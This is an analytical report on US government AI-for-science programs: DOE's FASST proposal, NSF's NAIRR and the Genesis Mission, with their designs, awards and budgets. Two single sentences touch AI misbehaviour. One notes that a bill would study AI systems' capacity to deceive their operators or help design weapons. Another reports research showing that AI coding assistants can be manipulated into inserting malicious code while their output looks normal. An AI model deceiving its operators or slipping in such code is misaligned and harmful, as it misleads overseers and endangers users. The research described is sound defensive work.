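# Should governments run national AI-for-science programs? The US Department of Energy's FASST proposal and Genesis Mission

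## 2024: FASST and the National AI Research Resource

National AI-for-science programs are government efforts to give researchers the computers, data and models they need to use AI in fields such as physics, chemistry and biology. In 2024 the US Department of Energy (DOE) proposed one, Frontiers in AI for Science, Security and Technology (FASST), but Congress never funded it. In November 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a similar program, the Genesis Mission, and put DOE in charge. The National Science Foundation (NSF) runs an older and smaller program, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). Supporters of the DOE programs argue that science needs models that companies have little reason to build. Critics reply that such programs cost too much, repeat what companies already do, or draw money from other research.

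### Laboratories, data and money

A large part of DOE is a science agency. The department owns 17 national laboratories, where about 40,000 scientists and engineers work, and pays contractors to run most of them. Its Office of Science, with a budget of a little over $8 billion a year, funds more physical science than any other federal body. The office also pays for machines that few universities could afford, such as particle accelerators and very bright X-ray sources, and lets outside researchers apply for time on them. In 2024 its supercomputers included Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, and Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. Both are exascale machines, which can perform a billion billion calculations a second.

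AI for science requires compute, the processing capacity to train and run models. Training passes data through a model and adjusts its parameters (the internal numbers that determine its output) to improve its predictions. Models with more parameters, or trained on more data, take more compute to train. AI for science also requires AI-ready data, which someone has cleaned, labeled and formatted so that a model can learn from them. Instruments seldom produce such data on their own. A detector image from an X-ray source, for example, is of little use for training without a record of the sample and the instrument's settings, in the same format as thousands of others.

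A scientific foundation model is a large model that developers train on data from across a field and can then adapt to many tasks in it. One for materials science might be trained on crystal structures and simulation results. Chemists could then adapt it to look for battery electrolytes, and metallurgists could adapt it to look for alloys.

Doing any of this on a national scale depends on Congress, which funds programs in two steps. An authorization allows a program to exist and suggests its size, and a separate appropriations bill provides the money. A program authorized for billions can receive far less.

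### What DOE proposed

FASST grew out of the laboratories, whose researchers held workshops in the summer of 2022 and published a report, *AI for Science, Energy, and Security*, the next year. OLCF, the supercomputing center at Oak Ridge, presented the report as a blueprint for expanding the country's scientific use of AI. DOE announced FASST on May 7, 2024, at a conference in Washington. David Turk, the deputy secretary of energy, asked the audience there to imagine a model "like ChatGPT for English — but it speaks physics and chemistry", according to Axios' *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative*.

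Helena Fu, who directed DOE's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies, made an economic argument for a public program. She said FASST would take on problems that companies will not or cannot invest in because it is the government that has an interest in solving them. Nuclear weapons work is the clearest example. The claim is harder to judge for open science, and one success from that period is evidence against it, since DOE had partnered with Microsoft to develop a battery material that uses 70 percent less lithium.

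A few weeks later, Rick Stevens, who heads Argonne's computing directorate and helped design FASST, gave more details of the plan to a committee that advises DOE on scientific computing. The policy news service of the American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported his figures in *‘AI for Science’ Initiative at DOE Gains Traction* (2024). Stevens gave 11 examples of foundation models, from particle physics to the electric grid, and suggested that another model might combine their outputs to answer questions that cross disciplines. Each model would need about 100 people to develop and evaluate it. DOE would need about 2,000 new staff in all, a little over half of them for the 11 models. Building the models could "completely consume" the Office of Science's two exascale computers, so DOE would have to buy more for other scientists to keep their computing time. About 200,000 researchers might use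 the finished models each day.

Stevens offered no cost estimate. He said the program would "fit" within the $32 billion a year for non-defense AI research in a bipartisan roadmap that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had released that May. That figure is only a ceiling, which is of little use to a legislator. DOE requested $455 million for AI projects in fiscal year 2025, 53 percent more than it had spent in 2023. Divyansh Kaushik, of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies, told Axios that FASST would arguably need tens of billions of dollars over five years. A former congressional staffer whom the laboratories had briefed recalled discussion of the same level of funding.

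Stevens told the committee that the leading AI companies would not do the work unprompted because they lacked the resources to train consumer-facing models on the enormous quantities of data that DOE's facilities generate. The laboratories had asked them, he said, and "they're interested in it; they can't afford to do it". His claim rests on private conversations and describes 2024, when the companies had fewer resources and less interest in science than they have now.

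The roadmap that DOE published on July 16, 2024 arranged the work in four parts, each of which supplied the next:

- **Data.** DOE would turn the repositories at its experimental facilities into AI-ready datasets for government, industry and academic partners.
- **Computing.** It would build a new generation of energy-efficient supercomputers for AI.
- **Models.** Researchers would train foundation models on those data and machines, and would also use them to study how large AI systems behave and how to make them safe.
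- **Applications.** Scientists would adapt the models to particular problems, among them battery materials, the electric grid and fusion.

In the Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm called the department the nation's steward of advanced supercomputing and presented FASST as an extension of that role. Dabbs (2024), in *DOE proposes AI to accelerate energy research*, quoted the accompanying fact sheet's sharper claim that without FASST the country "stands to lose its competitive scientific edge". Granholm's argument is good for the computing part of the plan but weaker for the models, since even Stevens conceded that American companies held the lead in commercial AI. Kaushik, who otherwise praised the initiative, warned that if DOE alone held a model trained on classified data, an adversary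 who broke into that one system might extract all of it.

### What the public told DOE

In September 2024 DOE asked outsiders how it should build FASST. Its questions included which scientific data to convert first into tokens, the units a model processes, and how the department should work with companies (Department of Energy, 2024). Replies were due on November 11. In December officials reopened the comment period until February 17, 2025, citing "overwhelming public interest" in the Department of Energy's *Notice of Request for Information (RFI) on Frontiers in AI for Science* (2024). The administration that had proposed FASST left office before the second deadline.

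Several respondents wanted FASST because it would be public. *Public Comment on Request for Information (RFI) on Frontiers in AI* (2024), from the consumer advocacy group Public Knowledge, makes this case most fully. The group argued that private firms may neglect research with large public benefits but little short-term profit, and that depending on a few of them for compute and models could lead to higher prices and worse products. It added that a government with its own experts could check companies' models independently. The group asked DOE to release the weights of its scientific models (the trained parameters, which let anyone run and modify a model) after safety testing. Mozilla (2024), the maker of the Firefox browser, also urged DOE to make the program "public" by default. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on Frontiers in AI for Science, Security, and Technology (FASST) Initiative*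 (2024) covered only open release and safety testing.

SIIA (2024), a trade association of software and platform companies with nearly 400 members, also supported FASST. It agreed that the market had historically underdeveloped science-oriented foundation models and that DOE should encourage them. But it held that DOE could not possibly reach its planned scale without commercial computing, and recommended that the department spread its work across several cloud providers. SIIA's members have an obvious interest in that advice. Its description of the data problem is more useful because it comes from the laboratories' own 2023 report: practices differ between DOE facilities, standard tools for sharing are missing, and nobody has set aside the resources needed to meet common data standards.

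The most searching reply came from Lockwood (2024), a former employee of a DOE laboratory who had moved to the AI industry. In *FASST will be DOE's opportunity to adapt, align, or...*, Lockwood argued that DOE no longer led in the technology it proposed to master, and disputed the claim in DOE's request that its exascale program helped to develop critical parts of the chips behind today's leading AI models. Nvidia's Tensor Cores, the circuits that make its chips fast at AI, first appeared in a DOE supercomputer, Summit, in 2018, yet DOE's launch announcement did not mention them. This omission is weak evidence about who shaped the design. The market figures are stronger evidence, since almost half of Nvidia's revenue in one recent quarter came from four customers, each of which bought more than DOE's computing programs could.

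Lockwood also found that DOE's experts used "foundation model" for two different things. In their presentations, they promised models with trillions of parameters, then cited as proof of success scientific models with a few billion, which a large machine can train in a couple of hours. The larger models would take far more computing time. Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model in 54 days on a machine of roughly exascale size. On Frontier, the same job would have taken three to six months of the entire computer, during which no other science could run, and a trillion-parameter model would at least double that. Lockwood advised leaving the giant models to industry and using them to generate training data for small, specialized ones. In Lockwood's view, DOE's best asset is its scientific data. This advice fits poorly with the promise to build "the world's most powerful" scientific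 AI systems, but it addresses Stevens's worry about consuming both exascale machines.

Another complaint was that DOE acquires supercomputers too slowly. It asked for bids on Frontier in 2018, and the machine entered the world supercomputer ranking in June 2022. The company xAI, working with Nvidia, took less than three weeks to go from installing the first rack of a machine of comparable class to running its first job. The intervals aren't directly comparable, because DOE's includes the whole purchase and much of the chip development. Still, a department that commits to hardware four years ahead will struggle in a field where the hardware changes every year or two.

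### The DOE AI Act

Six days before the roadmap appeared, Senators Joe Manchin of West Virginia, who chaired the Senate's energy committee, and Lisa Murkowski of Alaska introduced a bill to authorize FASST. Their *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024) would authorize $2.4 billion a year for five years, or $12 billion. The yearly figure is more than five times DOE's AI request for 2025 and equal to nearly 30 percent of the Office of Science's budget. At least eight research centers, each inside a national laboratory, would receive $30 million a year or more. DOE would hire and train at least 500 researchers, a quarter of the staff Stevens had in mind. It would also study the risks of AI systems, including their capacity to help design weapons or to deceive their operators.

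The bill defined a foundation model as one with at least tens of billions of parameters. That definition excluded the small scientific models that Lockwood thought DOE should concentrate on, though DOE could still have built some of them by adapting larger ones.

Manchin said in a statement reported by Utility Dive that using existing laboratories "instead of starting from scratch" would save taxpayers money and let the government move quickly. His argument fits the laboratories' staff and data, but it is weaker for their computers, because Stevens had just warned that the existing ones would not be enough.

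AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), an entry in a database of AI legislation, puts the House bill at $300 million a year from 2025 to 2030, an eighth of the Senate's annual figure. The House Science Committee approved the bill by voice vote in September 2024.

Manchin's committee approved an amended version of the Senate bill on November 19, in a batch of more than 70, and reported it to the full Senate two days later. The amended *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024) kept the four-part program, the eight centers and the 500 researchers, but dropped the $2.4 billion authorization and the guaranteed $30 million for each center. Its only funding clause was in a section the committee had added on screening foreign visitors to the laboratories.

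The reasons the bill went no further are partly inferred. At the November meeting, Manchin praised it, then said he would not let any bill with a cost to the government advance unless its sponsors found savings to cover it. His remarks, in the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Energy and Natural Resources Committee Clears Record Amount of Pending Legislation* (2024), do not identify the DOE AI Act as one of those bills. *Senators look to pass offshore energy, wildfire bills* (Streater, 2024) reports that he told reporters the same day that it would be hard to find room for a package on the Senate's crowded agenda. AIP's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), a record of the bill's progress, lists nothing after the committee vote. The Congress ended in January 2025, its unfinished bills lapsed, and Manchin left the Senate. Committees in both chambers had approved a version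 of the bill, so lateness and cost explain its failure better than hostility to the idea does. Even a signed law would only have authorized FASST, and DOE would still have needed an appropriation.

### NAIRR, the program at the National Science Foundation

Congress had already taken a different approach in a 2020 law, which told NSF, the agency that funds university research in nearly every field, to set up a task force on shared infrastructure for AI research. The NAIRR Task Force had 12 members from universities, government and private organizations. Their 2023 report, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem*, started from what they called an "access divide" between researchers at rich companies and universities, who had the data and compute for advanced AI work, and most others, who did not.

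Their remedy was a single web portal where researchers could apply for time on many different machines. Federal agencies would choose and pay outside providers, including cloud companies, to deliver computing as a service, and the organization running the portal would own few of the machines. A second, more secure zone would hold legally protected data, such as medical records.

| | FASST (2024 proposal) | NAIRR (2023 plan) |
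|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | DOE and its national laboratories | NSF, with a steering committee from several agencies and an independent operator |
| Who gets access | Laboratory scientists and other US researchers; industry also gets some datasets | Researchers and students at US universities, nonprofits, startups and small businesses |
| Who supplies the machines | DOE, largely at its own sites | Outside providers, including commercial clouds |
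| Cost | $2.4 billion a year for five years, in the first Senate bill | $2.6 billion over six years |

NAIRR would cost about $430 million a year on average, less than a fifth of the FASST figure. Most of the money, $2.25 billion, would go to computers, data and software, in rounds of $750 million every two years to keep the equipment current. The operator would need $55 million to $65 million a year. The NAIRR Task Force based these sums on recent prices and estimates of how many researchers would use the system, a fuller justification than DOE had offered for FASST.

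The price gap reflects a difference in purpose. NAIRR's managers would hand out compute and let researchers decide what to do with it, whereas DOE meant to assemble large teams and build particular models. A professor with an idea for auditing language models could apply to NAIRR, but would have had little to request from FASST except perhaps a dataset or a finished model.

NSF opened a pilot version of NAIRR in January 2024, which has since drawn more than 25 private and nonprofit partners that contribute resources such as cloud credits and model access. In July 2023, members of both parties had introduced the CREATE AI Act to make the program permanent by establishing it in law under NSF, but that Congress passed neither this bill nor the DOE AI Act. Sponsors reintroduced the CREATE AI Act in the House in 2025. Meanwhile, NSF has used its existing powers to set up an operations center,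 led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center with its counterpart at the University of Texas at Austin. NSF describes the center's task as turning the successful parts of the pilot into a lasting national service.

### Which agency should supply public compute?

Those who favor NSF argue for broad participation in AI research. The NAIRR Task Force reasoned that a field in which only well-funded groups can experiment will miss ideas and leave public problems unstudied. Asad Ramzanali, who was chief of staff of the White House science office under President Biden, says in *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) that NSF paid for decades of the research that led to present-day AI. He adds that the next advance may come from biologists, mathematicians or cognitive scientists who use the technology in ways that AI researchers would not think of. NSF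 funds all those fields, so it is better placed to find such people than DOE, whose missions are in energy and weapons.

DOE's advocates answer that access to chips is not enough to produce a scientific foundation model, which also requires cleaning the data, running a training job for months and testing the results. Stevens argued that only DOE had the interdisciplinary workforce, the supercomputers and the data in one organization. Work on classified data could hardly happen anywhere else. Public Knowledge, whose concern is public access, also chose DOE, arguing that it is both mission-driven and accountable to the public. The argument is persuasive for models that depend on DOE's own instruments, but much less so for the work of economists or computer-security researchers whose data have nothing to do with a national laboratory.

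The case for funding both programs is fairly strong because they serve different people. As Ramzanali puts it, "It's not a competition." Lockwood took a similar position in 2024, arguing that DOE buys too little to influence what chip manufacturers design, but that manufacturers might listen to the government if DOE and NAIRR asked for the same things. An NSF representative told Liu in April 2026 that the foundation's work complements DOE's and that NAIRR and Genesis are both essential to American leadership in AI.

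NSF made that statement while the White House was proposing to cut NSF's budget by more than half, and the agency had little reason to describe DOE as a rival. It matters more whether NAIRR keeps serving researchers outside DOE's program. In summer 2026 UIDP, a membership body for universities and companies that do research together, said that NAIRR "increasingly appears to be used exclusively as a support resource" for Genesis. This is one organization's impression, and NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes projects with no obvious tie to Genesis. In one, a team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette used NAIRR's machines to show that attackers could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting malicious code while their output looked normal. Under a plan like FASST, such a group would have had few ways to get compute.

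## November 2025 to autumn 2026: how the Genesis Mission works and the case for it

President Trump signed Executive Order 14363 on November 24, 2025. The order revived much of FASST's design without waiting for Congress, so it came with no new money. The Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the text of the order, compares the effort to the Manhattan Project. It makes the energy secretary, Chris Wright, responsible for carrying out the mission within DOE. Wright chose Darío Gil, the under secretary for science and a former director of IBM Research, to lead it. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, has "general leadership", which mostly means bringing in other agencies and keeping their work aligned.

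### The platform

The order tells DOE to build and run the American Science and Security Platform, a shared system that must offer researchers:

- compute, from DOE's supercomputers and from secure cloud services;
- AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out a series of steps, such as exploring possible designs or evaluating experimental results;
- tools for prediction, simulation and design;
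- scientific foundation models for the fields the mission covers;
- secure access to federal, open and privately owned datasets, and to synthetic data from DOE's own computers;
- tools for experiments and manufacturing that AI directs or assists.

In the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), Gil described the whole as "one closed-loop system". A model first predicts, for example, which alloys will survive a certain temperature. An autonomous laboratory then makes and tests the most promising ones, using software and robots to choose, run and interpret experiments with little human handling. Researchers add the results, including failures, to the training data, retrain the model and start again with better predictions.

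The order covers prediction and experiment but doesn't mention retraining, which appears in DOE's plans for "self-improving" models. The loop should work best where experiments are cheap and quick, as they are with small samples of material. Building many reactors to check a prediction is impractical, so researchers have to test reactor designs mostly in simulation.

### Awards, challenges and a competition

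DOE announced the first $320 million on December 10, 2025, most of it for national laboratories. Zhang (2025) noted in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* that some of the awards came from competitions that opened in 2024. Part of Genesis is therefore older work under a new name, and DOE would probably have paid for some of it anyway.

Four laboratories shared $40 million for the American Science Cloud, which is meant to host models and data for researchers across the country. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!*, a set of slides from March 2026, shows the cloud's structure. Supercomputers, laboratory data centers and commercial clouds form the bottom layer. Services above it find, clean and move data, and train and run models. Agents combine these services to carry out longer tasks. The first 17 infrastructure partners include the computing centers at Oak Ridge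 and Argonne and a digital replica of a fusion experiment at the company General Atomics.

Argonne received $30 million for the Transformational AI Models Consortium. Its teams write software that other Genesis projects can reuse to prepare data, evaluate models and coordinate agents. Some of them, called "data detectives" in the slides, find out what data exist and where.

Rick Stevens, who helped design FASST, is now deputy to the mission's technical director, Brian Spears of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The plan for models has changed since 2024, when Stevens wanted DOE to build its own set of foundation models. A presentation from LLNL (2026) describes a mix of "frontier industry capability" and DOE expertise. This approach is closer to Lockwood's advice to leave the largest models to companies.

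By late February 2026 DOE had published 26 national challenges, from fusion to the cleanup of old nuclear sites. Some have targets outsiders could check. For example, AI is supposed to make electric grid decisions 20 to 100 times faster and improve the cost and reliability of power by up to 10 percent. Others are vaguer, such as making particle accelerators "adaptive and autonomous". The list had grown to 33 by November, with other agencies taking part.

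In March DOE opened a $293 million competition covering 21 of the challenges, with awards of two sizes:

| | Phase I | Phase II |
|---|---|---|
| Award | $500,000 to $750,000 | $6 million to $15 million |
| Length | Nine months | Three years |
| Purpose | A small team builds one research workflow that uses AI and measures whether AI gives it an advantage | A larger team develops an approach that has already met the Phase I goals |

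More than 5,000 submissions arrived in six weeks, which Gil told Axios was about two and a half times DOE's previous record. In July the department selected 278, or roughly one in 18. Universities led 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four, according to DOE's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). Selection only opened negotiations, and DOE could still withdraw an award.

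The trade publication FedScoop put the July selections at $250 million. One nuclear project accounted for $60 million of that, four times the advertised maximum, and the others averaged less than $700,000.

In October DOE added 12 Phase II awards worth $159 million and six more in Phase I. DOE's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) gives a first-year total of 297 projects, one more than the two announcements combined. "Super Intelligence" is the department's new name for AI. The two rounds come to about $409 million, well above the advertised $293 million. DOE may intend to pay part of the longer awards from later budgets.

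Wright took the response as proof that American science has no shortage of ideas and that the program deserves more investment. The response does show strong demand, but scientists apply for the money that is available, and the administration was proposing to cut other research funds at the time.

### Deadlines and demonstrations

The order set a deadline for each early step:

| Due | Task | What followed |
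|---|---|---|
| January 23, 2026 | Send Kratsios at least 20 challenges | DOE had published 26 by late February |
| February 22 | Identify available computers, storage and networks | DOE did not have to publish the result |
| March 24 | Choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add more data | DOE did not have to publish the result |
| July 22 | Review robotic laboratories and production facilities | DOE did not have to publish the result |
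| August 21 | Seek to demonstrate a first working version on at least one challenge | DOE showed a video of the platform on July 22 |
| November 24 | Report to the president on the first year | DOE published a fact sheet on the anniversary |

In February, Gil said the teams were on track, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* (2026). The August deadline matters most because it called for a working platform.

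After several delays, DOE presented the platform at a summit in Washington, in a pre-recorded video that disappointed some of the audience. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) reports that the platform lets researchers sign in once, pick a commercial AI model and start work without arranging a purchase. They can also use simulation agents and laboratory datasets, and connect their own tools. Gina Tourassi, who heads computing at Oak Ridge, said the single sign-on had been both a technical and an administrative problem. Jens Dilling, director of the Thomas Jefferson National Accelerator Facility, whose staff had built parts of the platform, called it "very impressive" and said he was seeing it for the first time.

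Shared access will save researchers time, especially at universities without such arrangements of their own. But FedScoop's account of the video doesn't describe a full cycle from prediction to experiment and back. In September the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025), an overview page that the department keeps up to date, still described the platform as something Genesis "is building".

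Aires Tide, an experimental flight vehicle, gives DOE a better claim to have met the deadline. It was developed by the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE that maintains nuclear weapons. NNSA (2026) called it the platform's "first tangible demonstration". NNSA's laboratories designed the vehicle with AI and two supercomputers, made it with 3D printing, and in May dropped it twice from 32,000 feet over a test range in Utah. The agency says development was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster than with traditional manufacturing.

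Advanced manufacturing is one of the mission's challenges, so Aires Tide arguably satisfies the order. It is harder to say how much Genesis contributed. NNSA gives no start date, and the first flight came only six months after the order, so the work either moved very quickly or was already under way. The agency also doesn't separate the savings due to AI from those due to 3D printing.

DOE took less than a year to bring online Lux, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge built with the chipmaker AMD. Roach (2026) reported in *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* that Lux entered the world ranking in November at number 14. Lux is smaller than Frontier, but its quick delivery partly answers Lockwood's complaint about slow purchases.

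### One challenge: building reactors faster

The $60 million award went to Prometheus, a project to speed up the design, construction and operation of nuclear reactors. Idaho National Laboratory leads it, with three other national laboratories, universities and more than 20 companies, including the reactor developers X-energy, TerraPower and Oklo.

The data for such work include operating records from reactors. A separate Genesis challenge would add eight decades of nuclear research by digitizing old reports, notes and images. Engineers can use these data to build a digital twin, a virtual copy of a particular reactor for testing changes. They can also train a surrogate model, which approximates a slow physics simulation and runs far faster. A designer can then compare many reactor layouts in the time one full simulation would take, and run the full simulation only on the best. Measurements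 from real hardware show where the models were wrong and provide data for the next round.

Parts of this already exist. Argonne National Laboratory says the Prometheus team built the first digital twin of an operating reactor, showed that AI could control a simulated small reactor, and used AI to design hardware now installed in a test reactor. Some engineering analysis that took days now takes hours. Argonne doesn't date these milestones, so some may be older than Genesis.

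The project aims to make design and licensing ten times faster and manufacturing three times faster, but to only halve the overall time to deploy a reactor. For these targets to be consistent, the remaining stages, including construction on site, must shrink by less than half. Even if software prepares a license application sooner, a regulator still has to accept it, and concrete still needs time to set.

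Prometheus also aims to reduce the number of staff who run a plant. *Power Magazine* called the project a demonstration of an autonomous reactor, but Nuclear News' *INL teams with Nvidia in Prometheus project to accelerate nuclear deployment* (2026) reported that people would remain involved at each stage. Idaho National Laboratory plans to offer the finished tools as online software through the American Science Cloud and commercial clouds, so reactor companies outside the project could use them.

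### Speed, rivals and data

Gil made the case for urgency to the House Science Committee in December 2025. He said AI models can speed up work by factors of 100, 1,000 or even 10,000 compared with traditional systems. If an adversary changed its methods first, he argued, its scientists would be "1,000x better" rather than 10 percent better. The most obvious such adversary is China. Kratsios made a similar argument on Fox News, saying that Genesis would help the country "continue to outpace the world in scientific discovery". *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025) also quotes Kratsios describing Genesis as the largest mobilization of federal science since Apollo. Stevens has also cited global competition and compared the urgency to that of the Manhattan Project.

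Gil's numbers are for individual calculations and don't carry over to whole laboratories. If simulation takes a fifth of a project's time, a model that makes it instantaneous shortens the project by a fifth. Scientists still have to obtain samples, wait for instrument time and work out why a result is odd. The gain is much larger in fields where computing is the main obstacle. A rival that moved 20 or 30 percent faster across many fields would still be a serious concern and a good reason to hurry, though a less dramatic one than Gil's.

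The argument from data is stronger. The order describes federal scientific datasets as the world's largest such collection, and many come from instruments that no company owns. Gil told the committee that DOE would have to go "discipline by discipline and field by field" to make the data usable, and that doing so would extend AI's abilities from language and code to physics, chemistry and engineering. A company could in principle pay for this work, but it would need the government's permission and help from the people who ran the experiments.

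Most of that work remains. A year after the launch, Gil said that making existing datasets AI-ready still required "a huge amount of effort" (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). This supports the case for a public program, but it also means the government has yet to realize most of its main advantage over companies.

The laboratory directors emphasize what their staff could do with better tools. John Wagner, who directs Idaho National Laboratory and chairs the directors' council, said that Genesis would let scientists "work at the speed of innovation", and that nuclear power needs more urgency without any loss of safety. Johney Green, director of Savannah River National Laboratory, looked forward to using the platform "as it emerges". The directors know the work well, but their laboratories also receive much of the program's money.

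Gil and the Stanford physicist Kathryn Moler wrote in *Science* that AI should produce verifiable results, with data, methods and code open to public scrutiny. The order, however, requires strict vetting of the platform's users and controls on access to data and models. These restrictions are sensible for weapons research, but in open science they could leave outsiders unable to check a result unless DOE releases the model and data behind it.

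### Can anyone measure a doubling?

DOE's central promise is to "double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade", which requires growth of about 7 percent a year. The launch announcement gives no baseline or unit of measurement. In Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission*, Gil described the goal as doubling the productivity and impact of research spending, which is a different goal. If AI doubled each scientist's output but the computing bill also doubled the cost per scientist, output per dollar would not change.

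When the committee asked Gil how to judge success, he gave four measures, all of which could rise tenfold without increasing the rate of discovery. Two of them, AI computing capacity and the size and readiness of datasets, are inputs. The third, whether scientists adopt the models, shows that a tool is popular or convenient. The fourth, the models' ability to solve problems, comes closest to scientific output, but a model can do well on test problems without anyone making a discovery with it.

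Gil also gave Axios three goals with target dates: error-correcting quantum computers by 2028, commercially viable fusion plants in the 2030s, and 100,000 trained scientists and engineers within a decade. The first two would be real achievements and are easy to check. But neither would show that American science as a whole had become twice as productive, and many companies and governments are working toward both.

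The order itself sets a better standard by requiring the annual report to the president to cover "measurable scientific advances, publications, and prototype technologies". Publications are the easiest of these to count but probably the least useful measure, since AI also makes papers quicker to write. A fairer test would compare the time and cost of reaching a verified result with and without the new tools, on a task with a known history such as designing a reactor component or finding a material that meets a given specification. NNSA's figures for Aires Tide are of this kind, although the agency has not explained what it compared the vehicle with.

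In its summary of the first year's milestones, the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026) lists 297 research projects, $2.5 billion in tools and computing from partners, and a supercomputer. These are resources for research rather than scientific findings, which would be a lot to expect from projects that DOE selected only in July. Some of the early successes connected with Genesis clearly began before it. Within about two weeks of the order, for instance, Wright announced the commissioning of an automated system for experiments on microbes at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and said that it would support the mission.

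Better evidence may come from the small Phase I awards. Each team has to measure whether AI is improving its research, and about six months into the award DOE decides whether the team may compete for a larger one. The first decisions should come in early 2027. If DOE publishes the results, including those of the teams it turns down, outsiders will be able to see in which fields AI saved time.

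## 2026: who pays, and what scientists and Congress object to

Because the Genesis order provided no money, DOE has paid for the mission from its ordinary budget and from AI funding that Congress approved before the order. Other agencies have promised parts of their budgets. In November 2026 Gil told Wilkinson that the mission was "limited by funding" and that he had "no bigger priority in my life than Congress".

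### New money and redirected money

The clearest case of new money is the budget law that Trump signed on July 4, 2025. It gave DOE $150 million to prepare the laboratories' data for AI and start building scientific models. It also gave NNSA $115 million for AI, as part of $3.9 billion for nuclear weapons work that remains available through 2029, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026). Both sums were added to the annual budgets, but they are one-time funding, and Congress approved them more than four months before the order.

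They also don't cover what DOE has promised. Even if the department put the whole $150 million into its first $320 million of awards, it had to find about $170 million elsewhere, most likely in the Office of Science's existing budget. In July 2026 Gil announced several more sources, which AIP reported included over $250 million from DOE's own budget for research awards and over $800 million from members of a public-private consortium, though some of the consortium's money might be in-kind contributions.

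The largest commitment, more than $5 billion, came from about 15 agencies in the rest of the government. Kratsios told the House Science Committee on July 22 that this money would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies (Kovac 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). At the same hearing, he said total federal research funding would fall in 2027. The $5 billion therefore mostly gives AI a larger share of a shrinking total.

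The Defense Department said it was "on track" to commit over $200 million from its 2026 budget and over $1.3 billion later. If the $5 billion includes those sums, the military accounts for about 30 percent of it, and much of that share depends on budgets Congress had not yet passed. Agencies may also be counting AI research they would have funded anyway, as DOE did with some of its first awards.

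| Source | Amount | New or redirected? |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 budget law, for scientific data and models | $150 million | New, but approved before Genesis existed |
| 2025 budget law, for AI in nuclear weapons work | $115 million | New, but approved before Genesis existed |
| DOE's budget, for research awards | Over $250 million | Redirected, or already meant for similar work |
| Pledges from about 15 agencies | More than $5 billion | Mostly redirected; some depends on future budgets |
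| Unspent hydrogen funds, requested for 2027 | $1.2 billion | Redirected, if Congress agrees |

DOE may be counting its own awards toward the $5 billion, so adding the rows together could overstate the total. The table leaves out the $2.5 billion that companies have pledged.

### The cuts that Congress refused in 2026

Many scientists heard about Genesis after a year in which the administration had terminated research grants and proposed deep cuts. For fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025, it requested $155.2 billion for federal research, 21 percent less than the year before, according to American Association for the Advancement of Science figures reported by Higher Ed Dive. The request would have given NSF $3.9 billion, well under half its 2025 budget, and cut the Office of Science's budget by 14 percent.

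Congress refused. Senate appropriators released a bill with $8.8 billion for NSF. Scientific American's *Congress Proposes Strong Science Funding for 2026* quotes Patty Murray of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Appropriations Committee, as saying the package rejected a push to "let our competitors do laps around us". The act Trump signed on January 23, 2026, gave the Office of Science $8.25 billion.

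Some accounts put that budget at $8.4 billion instead. Both figures are official. The lower one is the new appropriation, and the higher one is what the House Appropriations Committee calls the "program level", which can include money from other sources. The $150 million gap may come from the 2025 budget law, which provided the same amount for scientific data and models. The lower figure is best for comparisons with 2027, because the administration's proposed 13 percent cut is calculated from it.

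### The 2027 request

In April 2026 the administration asked Congress to cut the Office of Science's budget by $1.11 billion, to $7.14 billion. It also asked for $1.2 billion for the new Office of AI and Quantum, which coordinates DOE's part of Genesis. That money would come from unspent funds that Congress provided in the 2021 infrastructure law for hydrogen hubs, which are regional projects to produce and use hydrogen. Both offices and a small new Office of Fusion report to Gil.

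The table gives the main figures in millions of dollars. They come from the Congressional Research Service and *FY2027 Appropriations Update* (Villafranca, 2026), a budget analysis for the American Geophysical Union.

| | 2026 budget | 2027 request | House committee's 2027 bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic Energy Sciences (chemistry, materials, X-ray sources) | 2,678 | 2,146 | 2,779 |
| Biological and Environmental Research | 854 | 396 | 800 |
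| Advanced Scientific Computing Research | 1,116 | 1,104 | 1,175 |
| Fusion Energy Sciences | about 805 | 755 | 800 |
| **Office of Science, including other programs** | **8,250** | **7,139** | **8,525** |
| Office of AI and Quantum | New office | 1,200 | 0 |
| Office of Fusion | New office | 10 | 0 |
| **All three offices** | **8,250** | **8,349** | **8,525** |

Under the request, Gil's offices would have about $99 million more than in 2026, an increase of roughly 1 percent, but they would spend the money differently. Zhang (2026) reported in *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* that the $1.2 billion would support three AI supercomputers, Lux, Equinox and Solstice, along with laboratory upgrades and work toward useful quantum computers. High energy physics and nuclear physics would each lose 9 percent. Across the Office of Science, the cuts would fall mostly on research,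 while many construction and equipment projects would get small increases. Fusion is the only division whose research budget would grow, but a large cut to ITER, an international reactor project in France, would more than offset that increase.

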